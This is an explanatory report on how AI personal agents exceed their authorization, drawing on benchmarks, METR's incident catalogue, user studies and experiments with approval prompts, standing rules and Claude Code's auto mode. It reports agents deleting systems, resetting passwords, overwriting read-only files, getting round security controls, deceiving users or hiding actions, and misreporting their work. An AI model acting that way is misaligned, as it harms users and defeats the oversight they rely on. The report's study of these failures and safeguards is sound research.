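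The evaluation organisation METR collected individual incidents instead. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, the same as the number of real cases behind AuthorizationBench, but the two sets are different. METR included only incidents in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intentions, whereas Zhang and colleagues count a forbidden action whether or not the agent showed any sign of knowing it was forbidden.

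Of METR's 44 incidents, 18 came from its own tests and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's system cards. In 25 of the 44, the agent also deceived someone or tried to hide what it had done. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

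The catalogue can't show how often agents overstep, because METR chose the most interesting incidents and has no count of the runs in which nothing happened. It also has little to do with personal agents, because METR compiled it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents that AI companies use internally. It is useful here mainly as evidence that some agents overstep even when they appear to know where the boundary is, a problem that clearer instructions alone wouldn't fix.

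### Why 19.2% is not the everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks to an agent can expect it to exceed its authorization in one. That rate applies only to tasks like those in their study, which they designed to encourage an agent to cross a particular line. Most everyday requests don't do this. An agent that checks tomorrow's weather or adds milk to a shopping list has little opportunity to overstep.

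If one in every 20 everyday tasks contained a temptation like those in the benchmark, and agents never overstepped in the other 19, they would overstep in about 1% of everyday tasks (19.2% divided by 20). Nobody has measured how common these situations are, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

Commercial products may also block some actions that the benchmark deliberately left open, which would lower the rate further. But the benchmark's short runs leave out long sessions like the one in which Yue's agent failed. Real users are also less clear and less available than the simulated user. The 44 original cases came from public, English-language sources, so they represent the failures that people notice and write about.

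The 19.2% is better understood as a measure of how agents behave once a tempting situation arises. Even that measure is limited, because the researchers tested only four models and no persistent assistants such as OpenClaw.

### Would the same agent do it again?

An agent that oversteps one time in five could do so at random, or every time on the same fifth of its tasks. Users can manage the second kind of agent much more easily, because they can learn which tasks not to give it.

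Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations, which gave 720 pairs of an agent and a task. The agents completed the task within scope in 75.7% of individual runs. In 63.6% of the pairs they did so all three times, and in 24.3% they overstepped at least once. (The first and last figures add up to 100% by coincidence.)

If each run had succeeded at random, with the same odds for every pair, only about 43% of pairs would have had three good runs (0.757³ ≈ 0.43). The actual figure was 63.6%, so good and bad runs must have clustered in particular pairs. Oversteps seem to have clustered too. At the benchmark's overall rate of 19.2%, random oversteps would have affected about 47% of pairs, nearly twice the actual share.

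If the overall rate in these repeated runs was also about 19%, the 175 affected pairs produced roughly 415 oversteps, an average of 2.4 in every three runs. An agent that oversteps once in a task will therefore probably do so again if it gets the same task. This doesn't help predict what it will do in a new task, and an agent that doesn't overstep in three runs of a task might still do so if it runs the task a hundred times.

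Agents are less consistent in whether they succeed, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a Princeton University team. They ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, mostly general-assistant jobs and some airline customer service. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1. One that approves a valid refund request in three runs out of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

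Consistency was low for all 15 models. Overall reliability, which also included measures such as sensitivity to wording, had improved only slightly over two years, while the models became far more accurate. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because they have more ways to approach a task. The newest models, however, broke far fewer of the rules that the team checked.

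The two sets of results are compatible. Completing a long task depends on many steps, any of which can go differently between runs, but an overstep may depend on a single judgement that a model makes the same way almost every time, such as whether a fourth file counts as one of the old ones.

Asking an agent how it would behave is a poor way to predict its behaviour. An agent that says it would check before deleting a file may delete it without checking. Pochampally showed ten models proposed actions and recorded how often they said that the user should approve first or that they needed more information. He then gave the models similar tasks to carry out with simulated tools. When acting, all ten stopped to ask the user less often than they had said was needed, and for one model the share fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

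### How small rates add up

Even a low rate matters to someone who uses an agent every day. If an agent oversteps in a share p of tasks, and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one overstep in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per task, the chance of at least one overstep in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Overstepping rate per task | In 10 tasks | In 100 tasks | In 1,000 tasks |
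|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If an agent oversteps a tenth as often per task, its user can give it ten times as many tasks before the risk of an overstep reaches the same level. If people respond to better agents by giving them ten times as much to do, they will see an overstep about as often as before.

The repeated runs suggest that tasks aren't fully independent, though. In an extreme case, an agent would always overstep in one kind of task out of 100 and never in the rest. Someone who has it summarise the news every morning could go 100 days without a problem, while someone whose daily task was the bad kind would see 100 oversteps. The average across all users would still be one overstep per 100 tasks, but most people with a fixed routine would never see any. Someone who gives the agent a different errand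 each time would face odds close to the 63% in the table, and companies advertise personal agents for varied errands.

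## Which failures users report and which they tolerate

AuthorizationBench counts an overstep whether or not the user would mind it. To find out what users do mind, Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 students in a study at Virginia Tech, released in July 2026. Each student used OpenClaw for five errands, always in the same order. After each errand, the students scored the agent from 1 to 5 on seven points, including how well it had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

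| Errand | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky. Eighteen wanted a preview. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. One said it was risky to let OpenClaw send an email unchecked, "but it did a good job with the information provided".

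This is delegation regret. The students wanted a chance to say no beforehand. Their regret differs from disappointment with poor work because a more capable agent wouldn't prevent it, and from automation surprise because they understood what had happened.

The agent hadn't clearly overstepped, either. Its task was to write and send an email, and one student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it once it was written. The student still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the email, "because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

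Some students also felt regret even when the agent hadn't sent anything from the computer. While planning the schedule, OpenClaw replied in the chat but also saved a file, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find it. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file. A sentence telling them about it afterwards would probably have been enough, but telling someone that their email has already been sent doesn't help much.

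Even so, none of the students ruled out using OpenClaw. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. But the professor was fictional and the email went to a test account, so what they regretted had no real consequences for them.

### What made the email different?

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that users want to approve an action when it both can't be undone and is visible to other people. Their best evidence is the last of the five errands. They designed it to have the highest stakes, because a student who submits the wrong file could lose marks, but it produced the weakest wish for approval. The agent only named a file, which the student could open and check before submitting anything, whereas the email reached someone else immediately and couldn't be recalled.

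The five errands included neither a permanent but private action, such as erasing a file for good, nor a public but reversible one, such as adding an event to a shared calendar, so they can't show which of these properties mattered. The email was also the only errand in which the agent did anything outside the student's computer, so the students may just have been distinguishing between advice and action.

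Trust may also have dropped for other reasons. The email had the lowest score for success, and people trust an agent less when they like its work less. It was also the second errand, when the students were still new to OpenClaw. These reasons explain the drop in trust much better than they explain the wish for approval, which was 1.8 points higher for the email than for any other errand, with comments overwhelmingly about the missing preview. The trust score for the email was 3.10, still just above the middle of the scale.

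Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause, and they want an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately. Summer Yue's case suggests that a private action can also alarm people, because nobody else could see her mail disappearing.

A larger survey seems at first to contradict the finding about email. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various everyday tasks they would want it to do. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than health or work tasks.

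But these people were judging a description of a task and could imagine an agent that showed them its draft, while the students had just watched an email go out. Wheeler and colleagues asked how the AI should do the task. In 48% of the answers, people wanted it to do the work itself, and in 66% they wanted it to help or work alongside them (an answer could count as both). They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override in only 9%. People may not think to ask for a preview until something has been sent without one.

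### What people complain about on Reddit

*Babysitting AI Agents*, published in October by Mittal and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Georgia Tech, covers a wider range of complaints. The researchers analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They left out complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough and looked for cases in which it had handled a job in a way the user didn't expect. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into the researchers' 23 categories.

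The largest group of reports (29.0%) concerned agents that wasted time or money or failed to stop when they should have. More than half of these were about agents that kept running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Another 26.8% of reports concerned agents that ignored instructions or departed from the agreed plan, and 17.3% concerned agents that gave a false account of what they had done or could do.

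Mistakes about the limits of the agent's authority made up 15.7% of reports. Of these, 956 (about 14% of all reports) were about agents doing too much on their own, and 81 were about agents asking permission too often. Users therefore complained about overstepping about 12 times as often as about needless questions. Overstepping may not be 12 times as common, though, because few people would bother to write a post about an unnecessary question.

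Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21%, while the share about waste and stopping grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so people give them longer jobs, which offer more opportunity for waste. This is plausible, but because these are shares of a total, a fall in one raises the others even if nothing else changes.

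The bigger problem in applying this evidence to personal agents is that most of these people were programming. Almost three-quarters of the posts that described a failure came from three forums devoted largely to coding tools. A programmer may leave an agent running for an hour, pay for what it uses and then inspect every line it has changed. Someone whose agent books restaurants would have different complaints and fewer ways to discover that something had gone wrong.

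In a check against human readers, the language model also missed about a third of the failures they had identified, although nearly all the failures it reported were correct.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on the bias towards coding, because it draws on posts about OpenClaw from across Reddit. The researchers used a language model to classify 73,093 first-hand accounts by what each writer cared about and whether the agent had satisfied it. The agent had done so in 54.6% of accounts overall, but in only 35.3% of those about what a job consumed and cost, the lowest figure for any of the 18 aspects studied. One user found that OpenClaw was running a language model 48 times a day, at the user's expense, just to check whether anything was scheduled.

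So waste also bothers users of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, though many of them are programmers. It may bother the public less. Muse is free, so its users aren't charged when an agent spends hours repeating itself without making progress.

### Common failures and serious ones

People post about what annoyed or amazed them, so Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August. When first asked for an example of an agent going wrong, only about half described a specific failure. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories and said whether something similar had happened to them. The scenarios reminded participants of failures they hadn't reported. For example, nobody had mentioned flattery or excessive apology at first, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it said they had experienced it.

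| What the agent did | Share of Reddit reports | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounded surer than it should have | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposed private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Exploited a loophole in the goal | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Agreed with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flattered the user or apologised too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
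| Got round a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Across all 23 categories, the number of Reddit reports of a failure was unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Reddit reports are good for discovering what kinds of failure exist, but not for judging which are common.

Participants worried less about the most common failures than about rarer ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the severity of getting round a security control at 4.24 and exposing private information at 4.14. They rated asking for permission too often at 1.93 and wrongly claiming to have or lack a tool at 1.83.

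Participants were also least willing to delegate again when an agent got round a security control. They rated their likelihood of giving an agent similar tasks again at 2.14 on average, where 2 meant "slightly unlikely". In one scenario, a user tells an agent that a file is read-only, and the agent gives itself permission to edit the file and overwrites it. A personal agent might do something similar while shopping. Instinct reportedly reset the password when a site blocked a purchase.

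Users understandably worry more about an agent that removes a technical restriction than about one that ignores an instruction. A user whose agent ignores an instruction can still restrict it by technical means, but if the agent removes the restriction too, the user may have to either watch it constantly or stop using it.

The low score for needless questions fits what the students wanted from OpenClaw, since a user can answer an extra question with one click but can't unsend an unwanted email. However, participants were rating a single irritating episode, and someone who gets 50 requests a day might start approving them without reading them.

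Participants also thought that more serious failures would be harder to notice, with a strong correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability across the 23 categories. Users can see flattery on the screen, whereas a disabled control may appear only in a log that nobody opens. Unnoticed failures also have longer to do damage.

However, part of the correlation may come from who did the rating. People who hadn't experienced a failure tended to rate it as both more serious and harder to notice, and they made up most of the raters for the gravest categories. Twelve of the 17 people who rated getting round a security control had never experienced it, and the same was true of 13 of the 14 who rated exposure of private information. Lack of experience can't explain most of the difference in severity, because experience lowered the ratings by less than a point on average, while getting round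 a control scored 2.3 points higher than asking too often.

The count of people who had experienced each failure has a similar weakness, because people can't report that an agent bypassed a security control if they never noticed. The sample is also very small. If 5 of 17 people have had an agent bypass a security control, the true share among similar users could be between about 10% and 56%.

### Why do people who have lived through a failure mind it less?

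The 73 participants gave 365 ratings, 187 of them for failures they had experienced themselves. People who hadn't experienced a failure but could imagine it rated it 0.60 points more serious on average than people who had experienced it, and were 0.87 points less willing to delegate again. The gaps were wider for people who didn't think the failure would happen to them.

Researchers who study how people react to mistakes by algorithms have often found that a bad experience makes people less tolerant. Wheeler and colleagues recount classic work on "algorithm aversion", in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still did better than a human. Those experiments were about predictions and advice, not agents, but the experimenters decided who saw the mistakes, which makes cause and effect much easier to separate than in a survey.

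The most encouraging explanation for users' tolerance of failures is that they learn from them. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants discarded all of an agent's changes and made the correction by hand. The participant now sets explicit limits for the agent and checks its changes instead of trusting its summary. They called the failure slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again. In general, people who had experienced a failure proposed clearer instructions and more checking, while those imagining one more often proposed restricting the agent's permissions.

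Learning could well explain the greater willingness to delegate, because someone with a routine for catching mistakes has less to fear from the next one. It explains the milder severity ratings less well. Participants were rating how serious their own episode had been, and precautions they adopted afterwards couldn't have made it less serious. They may also have learned the wrong lesson, since the most common remedy, at 36%, was new instructions, which an agent can easily lose or ignore.

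**Habituation** would mean that people stop minding a failure because they have seen it so often. Respondents to the survey reported whether the failure had happened once or twice, several times or many times, but Mittal and colleagues combined the three answers in their analysis, so it can't show whether ratings got milder with repetition. Milder ratings from people who had seen the failure more often would suggest habituation but not prove it, because those who minded most might have given up on the agent before the failure could happen many times.

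**Departure** is a serious possibility because the researchers recruited people who were still using agents, most of them every day. Suppose 100 people experience a failure, and half rate its severity at 2 and half at 4, for an average of 3. If 10% of those who rated it 2 and 60% of those who rated it 4 then stop using agents, 45 and 20 remain, and their average is about 2.6. The average has fallen by 0.4 although nobody has changed their rating. Nearly four in five of those who rated it 4 would have to leave to produce the whole gap of 0.6.

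That many departures seems unlikely, because people fed up with one agent can switch to another and still qualify for the survey. Ma and colleagues report that OpenClaw users rarely gave up on agents after repeated failures. They changed the model, tried another service or gave the agent easier work. But this finding comes from a close reading of a small sample of posts, and people who have given up on agents mostly stop posting about them. Some early users of Instinct disconnected it after one mistake, while others kept using it.

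A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire had the two groups rate different things. People who had experienced a failure rated its most recent occurrence. The others rated how serious it would be if it happened, just after reading a scenario based on Reddit posts, which tend to describe the more dramatic cases. In one scenario about an agent departing from its plan, the agent wipes a company's entire live database. A participant picturing that loss would rate the failure as more serious than an equally tolerant participant whose own agent had only skipped a step.

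This probably accounts for a good part of the gap, because it can happen without anyone learning, getting used to anything or leaving. Mittal and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They cite the "description-experience gap" in research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience.

One reason for that gap is that users usually haven't experienced the rarest and worst outcomes. If one overstep in 100 is a disaster, someone who has experienced five oversteps has about a 95% chance of having seen no disasters. They may be right to be relaxed about the typical overstep but still misjudge how bad the worst one could be.

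To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow new users from their first day, ask them the same questions before and after each failure, and keep in touch with those who quit. Pochampally and colleagues also want to know whether delegation regret fades with experience. Nobody appears to have run such a study.

### Authority that widens over time

People who tolerate an agent's mistakes may also give it more to do. In the posts that Ma and colleagues read, OpenClaw users who liked what it could do by itself kept letting it do more. One was working on "getting mine a phone number, and access to a debit card".

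An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident can count under more than one. In the most common kind, with 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user had asked for in the current task. Another kind, "overextension of delegated authority", covers 44 incidents in which permission given for one purpose was carried over to something else. In 28 of those 44, the agent was working largely on its own.

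The main example given of an agent's authority growing over time comes from Amazon. In December 2025, its programming agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it skip the two-person approval such changes normally required. It deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The failure was serious, but it isn't a very good example of gradual growth because the agent received all of the engineer's permissions at once.

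Microsoft's Copilot fits the description better. It kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private, because it still had access to copies from when they were public. Nobody had given it new permission, but its old permission remained in effect after the reason for it had gone. Similarly, Instinct summarised Claire Vo's inbox three hours after she had disconnected it.

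Permissions that are sensible individually can also combine to allow actions the user never considered. Suppose someone connects their email to get a morning summary, later adds a bank card to buy a train ticket, and then shares their contacts to arrange a party. The agent can now reset the user's password at a shop through the inbox, buy something with the card and have it delivered to a friend. The number of pairs to consider grows faster than the number of permissions, from three pairs with three permissions to 45 with ten.

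Wang and colleagues took their incidents from two public databases that rely heavily on news reports, so the counts overrepresent severe and newsworthy cases and don't measure how often authority widens in ordinary use. Most of the incidents with highly autonomous agents are also recent, which makes it hard to separate the effects of autonomy from those of newer technology and changing news coverage.

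They also describe how people stop supervising a system that has worked well for a long time. A Tesla driver who died in a crash in 2016 had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months. It was engaged for 37 minutes of his last journey, and his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. He had grown used to nothing going wrong, which is different from getting used to failures. Yue similarly said that her weeks of using an email assistant on a toy inbox had made her overconfident.

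After using an agent for a long time without incident, people tend to give it more access and watch it less. Permissions that expired every few months would prompt them to review what they had allowed, although many would probably renew the whole list with one tap.

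## Do approval prompts and standing rules stop unwanted actions

Users can approve or refuse a single action when prompted, or set a standing rule, such as "never delete", that covers all actions of that kind in advance. If the harness enforces these prompts and rules, they still apply when the model has lost the user's instruction, as Yue's agent apparently had. But they protect people only if people refuse the right prompts and set the right rules, and an experiment from August 2026 suggests that many don't.

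### A simulated day with an assistant

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited American adults through a user-testing service and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The 113 people in the final analysis each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, which took about 11 minutes. The assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the day's assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

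One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. For another group of 44, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, so eight went ahead automatically and participants decided on the other ten. The remaining 35 people first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell under none of the rules and went ahead automatically.

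| | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the extra actions blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| **Prompts per person** | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| **Average time spent** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Standing rules blocked a share of unwanted actions 20.1 percentage points lower than approving each action did and 14.5 points lower than model review did, after adjustment for the order of the actions and differences between them. The gap with model review could be due to chance once Yan corrects for multiple comparisons. More than half of the people with standing rules joined after random assignment had ended, but they don't explain the result, because the gap with approving each action was 25 points without them.

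The most protective design still let two in five of the extra actions through. In the second group, the reviewing model flagged all seven extra actions for participants to review, and they approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, none of the seven would have gone ahead, but participants would also have lost three things they had asked for, including the ride to the airport.

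### Why the rules stopped so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Because "ask" rules postpone the decision, participants still had to make most of the decisions when prompted.

The 35 participants faced 245 extra actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, of which participants approved 133 and refused 66. So participants personally approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went through.

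Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Someone who set "never" for spending would have had no ride to the airport. But both actions that involved reading private information went beyond the assigned tasks, so setting "never" for that category would not have interfered with those tasks. Only 10 of 35 participants did so, though participants couldn't have known when they set the rule that the tasks wouldn't require reading private information.

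It's harder to explain why people with standing rules approved 67% of the prompts they saw for extra actions, while people who approved everything individually allowed only 40%. Selection could explain part of the difference, because participants who were sure they would refuse an action could set "never" and see no prompt for it. But selection can't explain why the group with standing rules blocked less overall, since the 39.6% of extra actions it blocked includes those stopped by "never" rules. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risky decisions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

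More specific rules might work better. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes settings that let a user always allow Claude to read their calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Yan suggests software could also learn from repeated approvals. For example, after a user has approved several messages to a roommate, it could offer to allow all messages to that person while still asking about new recipients.

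The software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan's program used a language model to sort real tools into such categories by their names and descriptions. In a simulation with 120 tools, a "never" rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

### Is an approved action still unwanted?

Someone could object that these people got what they wanted, and that a low blocking rate might just mean the AI assistant made good suggestions. If a human assistant suggests travel insurance and the boss agrees, nobody says the assistant overstepped.

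The approval rates for individual actions give this objection some support:

| Extra action | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules, when set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
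| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Participants evidently read the prompts, because they nearly always approved a harmless phone call and were most reluctant to approve announcing that they were away from home. Those who were asked to approve each action blocked 68% of the actions other than the phone call.

Yan answers that whether people like an action is separate from whether they assigned it. Some people would prefer the assistant to ask before paying for the airport ride, even though the user had assigned it, and some were glad to have the insurance, which nobody had assigned. The experiment scores actions only by whether they belonged to the assigned tasks. Its results therefore show that standing rules did less to keep the assistant to its tasks, but not that participants ended up with things they disliked.

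The distinction is sound, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. An agent that asks and gets a yes has stayed within its authorization scope, because the user has just widened it. It then matters whether the user meant the yes. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight situations, such as reading their private messages without being asked. In 56 cases, someone with an "ask" rule had answered "never" and later received a prompt for that action. They approved it in 24 cases. They may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, or the prompt may have made a bad idea look like a normal next step.

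At the end, participants also marked each completed action as fine, not what they wanted, or unsure. Those answers would be the best test of the objection, but Yan doesn't appear to report them. Real users might also be more careful, because the lounge pass cost participants nothing and the bank transactions weren't theirs.

### After the fiftieth prompt

Eighteen prompts are too few to tire most people. Heavy users of agents see many more and may eventually stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The best field evidence comes from Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers.

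Users approved 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show that users approve carelessly, because if 97 in every 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will also approve 97% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an October study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approval to fatigue and pressure to deliver, and cautions against reading it as growing trust.

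Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad command. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced the text of one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

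The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so real programmers probably block more than 13.6%. Anthropic also published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. But the gap between the testers' 13.6% and auto mode's 89.0% is very large, and the testers stopped only six commands that auto mode had missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

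Anthropic looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, auto mode missed 17%. In the missed cases, the reviewing model usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual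 and team plans, so auto mode's reliability now matters to many people who don't program.

Prompts are especially hard to judge when they show a technical command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says office workers can't be expected to evaluate such commands. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for these workers, runs code inside a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has shared.

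People review approval requests more carefully when there is something substantial to read. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may mostly be correcting the approach rather than catching dangers.

### How supervision changes with experience

New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

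That is plausible, but not all interruptions are supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. People who dislike the product may also leave before their 750th session.

The method would also work poorly for personal agents, because an agent sends an email in a second, and someone who delegates errands to free up time won't be watching.

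### When should an agent ask?

An agent has to ask before some actions to avoid doing harm, but asking about every action wears its user out. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, proposed a way to decide when to ask. It described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then compared the expected values of opening the calendar, asking first, and doing nothing, and chose the option with the highest value.

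A simplified version of the rule needs three numbers. Let q be the chance that an action is wrong, L the cost if it is, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Acting without asking costs q × L on average. If the user always gives the right answer, asking costs c. So the agent should ask when

q × L > c

Suppose it takes the user half a minute to answer a question from the agent. If an email has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one takes 40 minutes to put right, sending it without asking loses the user an average of 5% × 40 = 2 minutes. That is longer than answering a question takes, so the agent should ask. A file search with the same 5% chance of being wrong would waste only a minute if it were wrong. Searching without asking therefore loses an average of 5% × 1 = 0.05 minutes, so the agent should just search.

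Horvitz's third option is to do nothing. If there is a 2% chance that the user wants a lounge pass, and the pass would be worth ten minutes to them, suggesting it is worth 0.2 minutes on average but takes half a minute, so the agent shouldn't even ask. Yan's assistant did ask, and about a third to three-fifths of the people who saw the prompt bought the pass.

The rule fails if the agent gets either number wrong. If it puts the chance of a bad email at 1% instead of 5%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.4 minutes and sends the email without asking. Over 100 such emails, about five would go wrong and take 200 minutes of the user's time, whereas asking each time would have taken 50. The agent would make the same mistake if it assumed a bad email would take 8 minutes of the user's time instead of 40. Overestimates lead to needless questions. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of a failed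 file search at 60% will ask about every search.

An agent is especially likely to underestimate risk when it is about to overstep, because if it has misunderstood what the user wants, it has no reason to expect an error. If it treats a home address as the routine answer to a buyer's question, it will rate the harm of sending it as near zero. One remedy is for the harness to set the harm score instead of the model. If the harness gave every outgoing email a score of 40, the agent would ask the user whenever it put the chance of error above 1.25%. LookOut let users set the thresholds.

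The simplified rule also assumes that asking prevents the mistake. If users catch only a share r of bad emails, asking saves r × q × L. If r is 59.6%, the share people blocked when approving each action in Yan's experiment, asking would save about 1.2 minutes per email, more than the half minute it takes. If r is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, asking would save less than 0.3 minutes, so it would waste time. The two rates come from very different actions, so this is only an illustration. A needless prompt wastes half a minute and may also lower r by making the user less likely to catch the next mistake.

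Nor does the calculation count delegation regret over an email that contains no mistake.

Horvitz's rule deals with one decision at a time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) extends the idea to long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If an agent enters the wrong date in the second of ten booking steps and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a check after the fifth step, it would have to redo only four. In a study with 48 people, checks at calculated points reduced the time to complete tasks by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. Those checks were placed to save time, but a check meant to prevent harm has to come before any irreversible step.

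### Undo, delays and spending limits

Besides asking for approval, an agent could reduce the harm from mistakes by acting first and letting the user undo the result, waiting before it acts, or working within a fixed limit.

A user can restore an email from the trash but can't take back one that somebody has read. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) divides actions into those that software can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, those that are difficult to recover from and those that are irreversible. A refund, for example, compensates for an unwanted purchase but doesn't restore the lost time. According to the paper, having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone, because undoing an action also requires a record of the earlier state and permission to restore it. Bird's agent could cancel a stranger's place on the waiting list but didn't have permission to restore it.

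*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found that the rarest kind of recovery was undoing outside effects such as payments and deletions. It also reports that tests usually check whether an action was right, not whether anyone could reverse a wrong one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more checking it needs beforehand.

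If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, there might be few enough prompts for people to read. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents running on Claude appeared irreversible. But almost half of all the actions were software work. Personal agents send messages and spend money more often, so they would probably have to ask more often.

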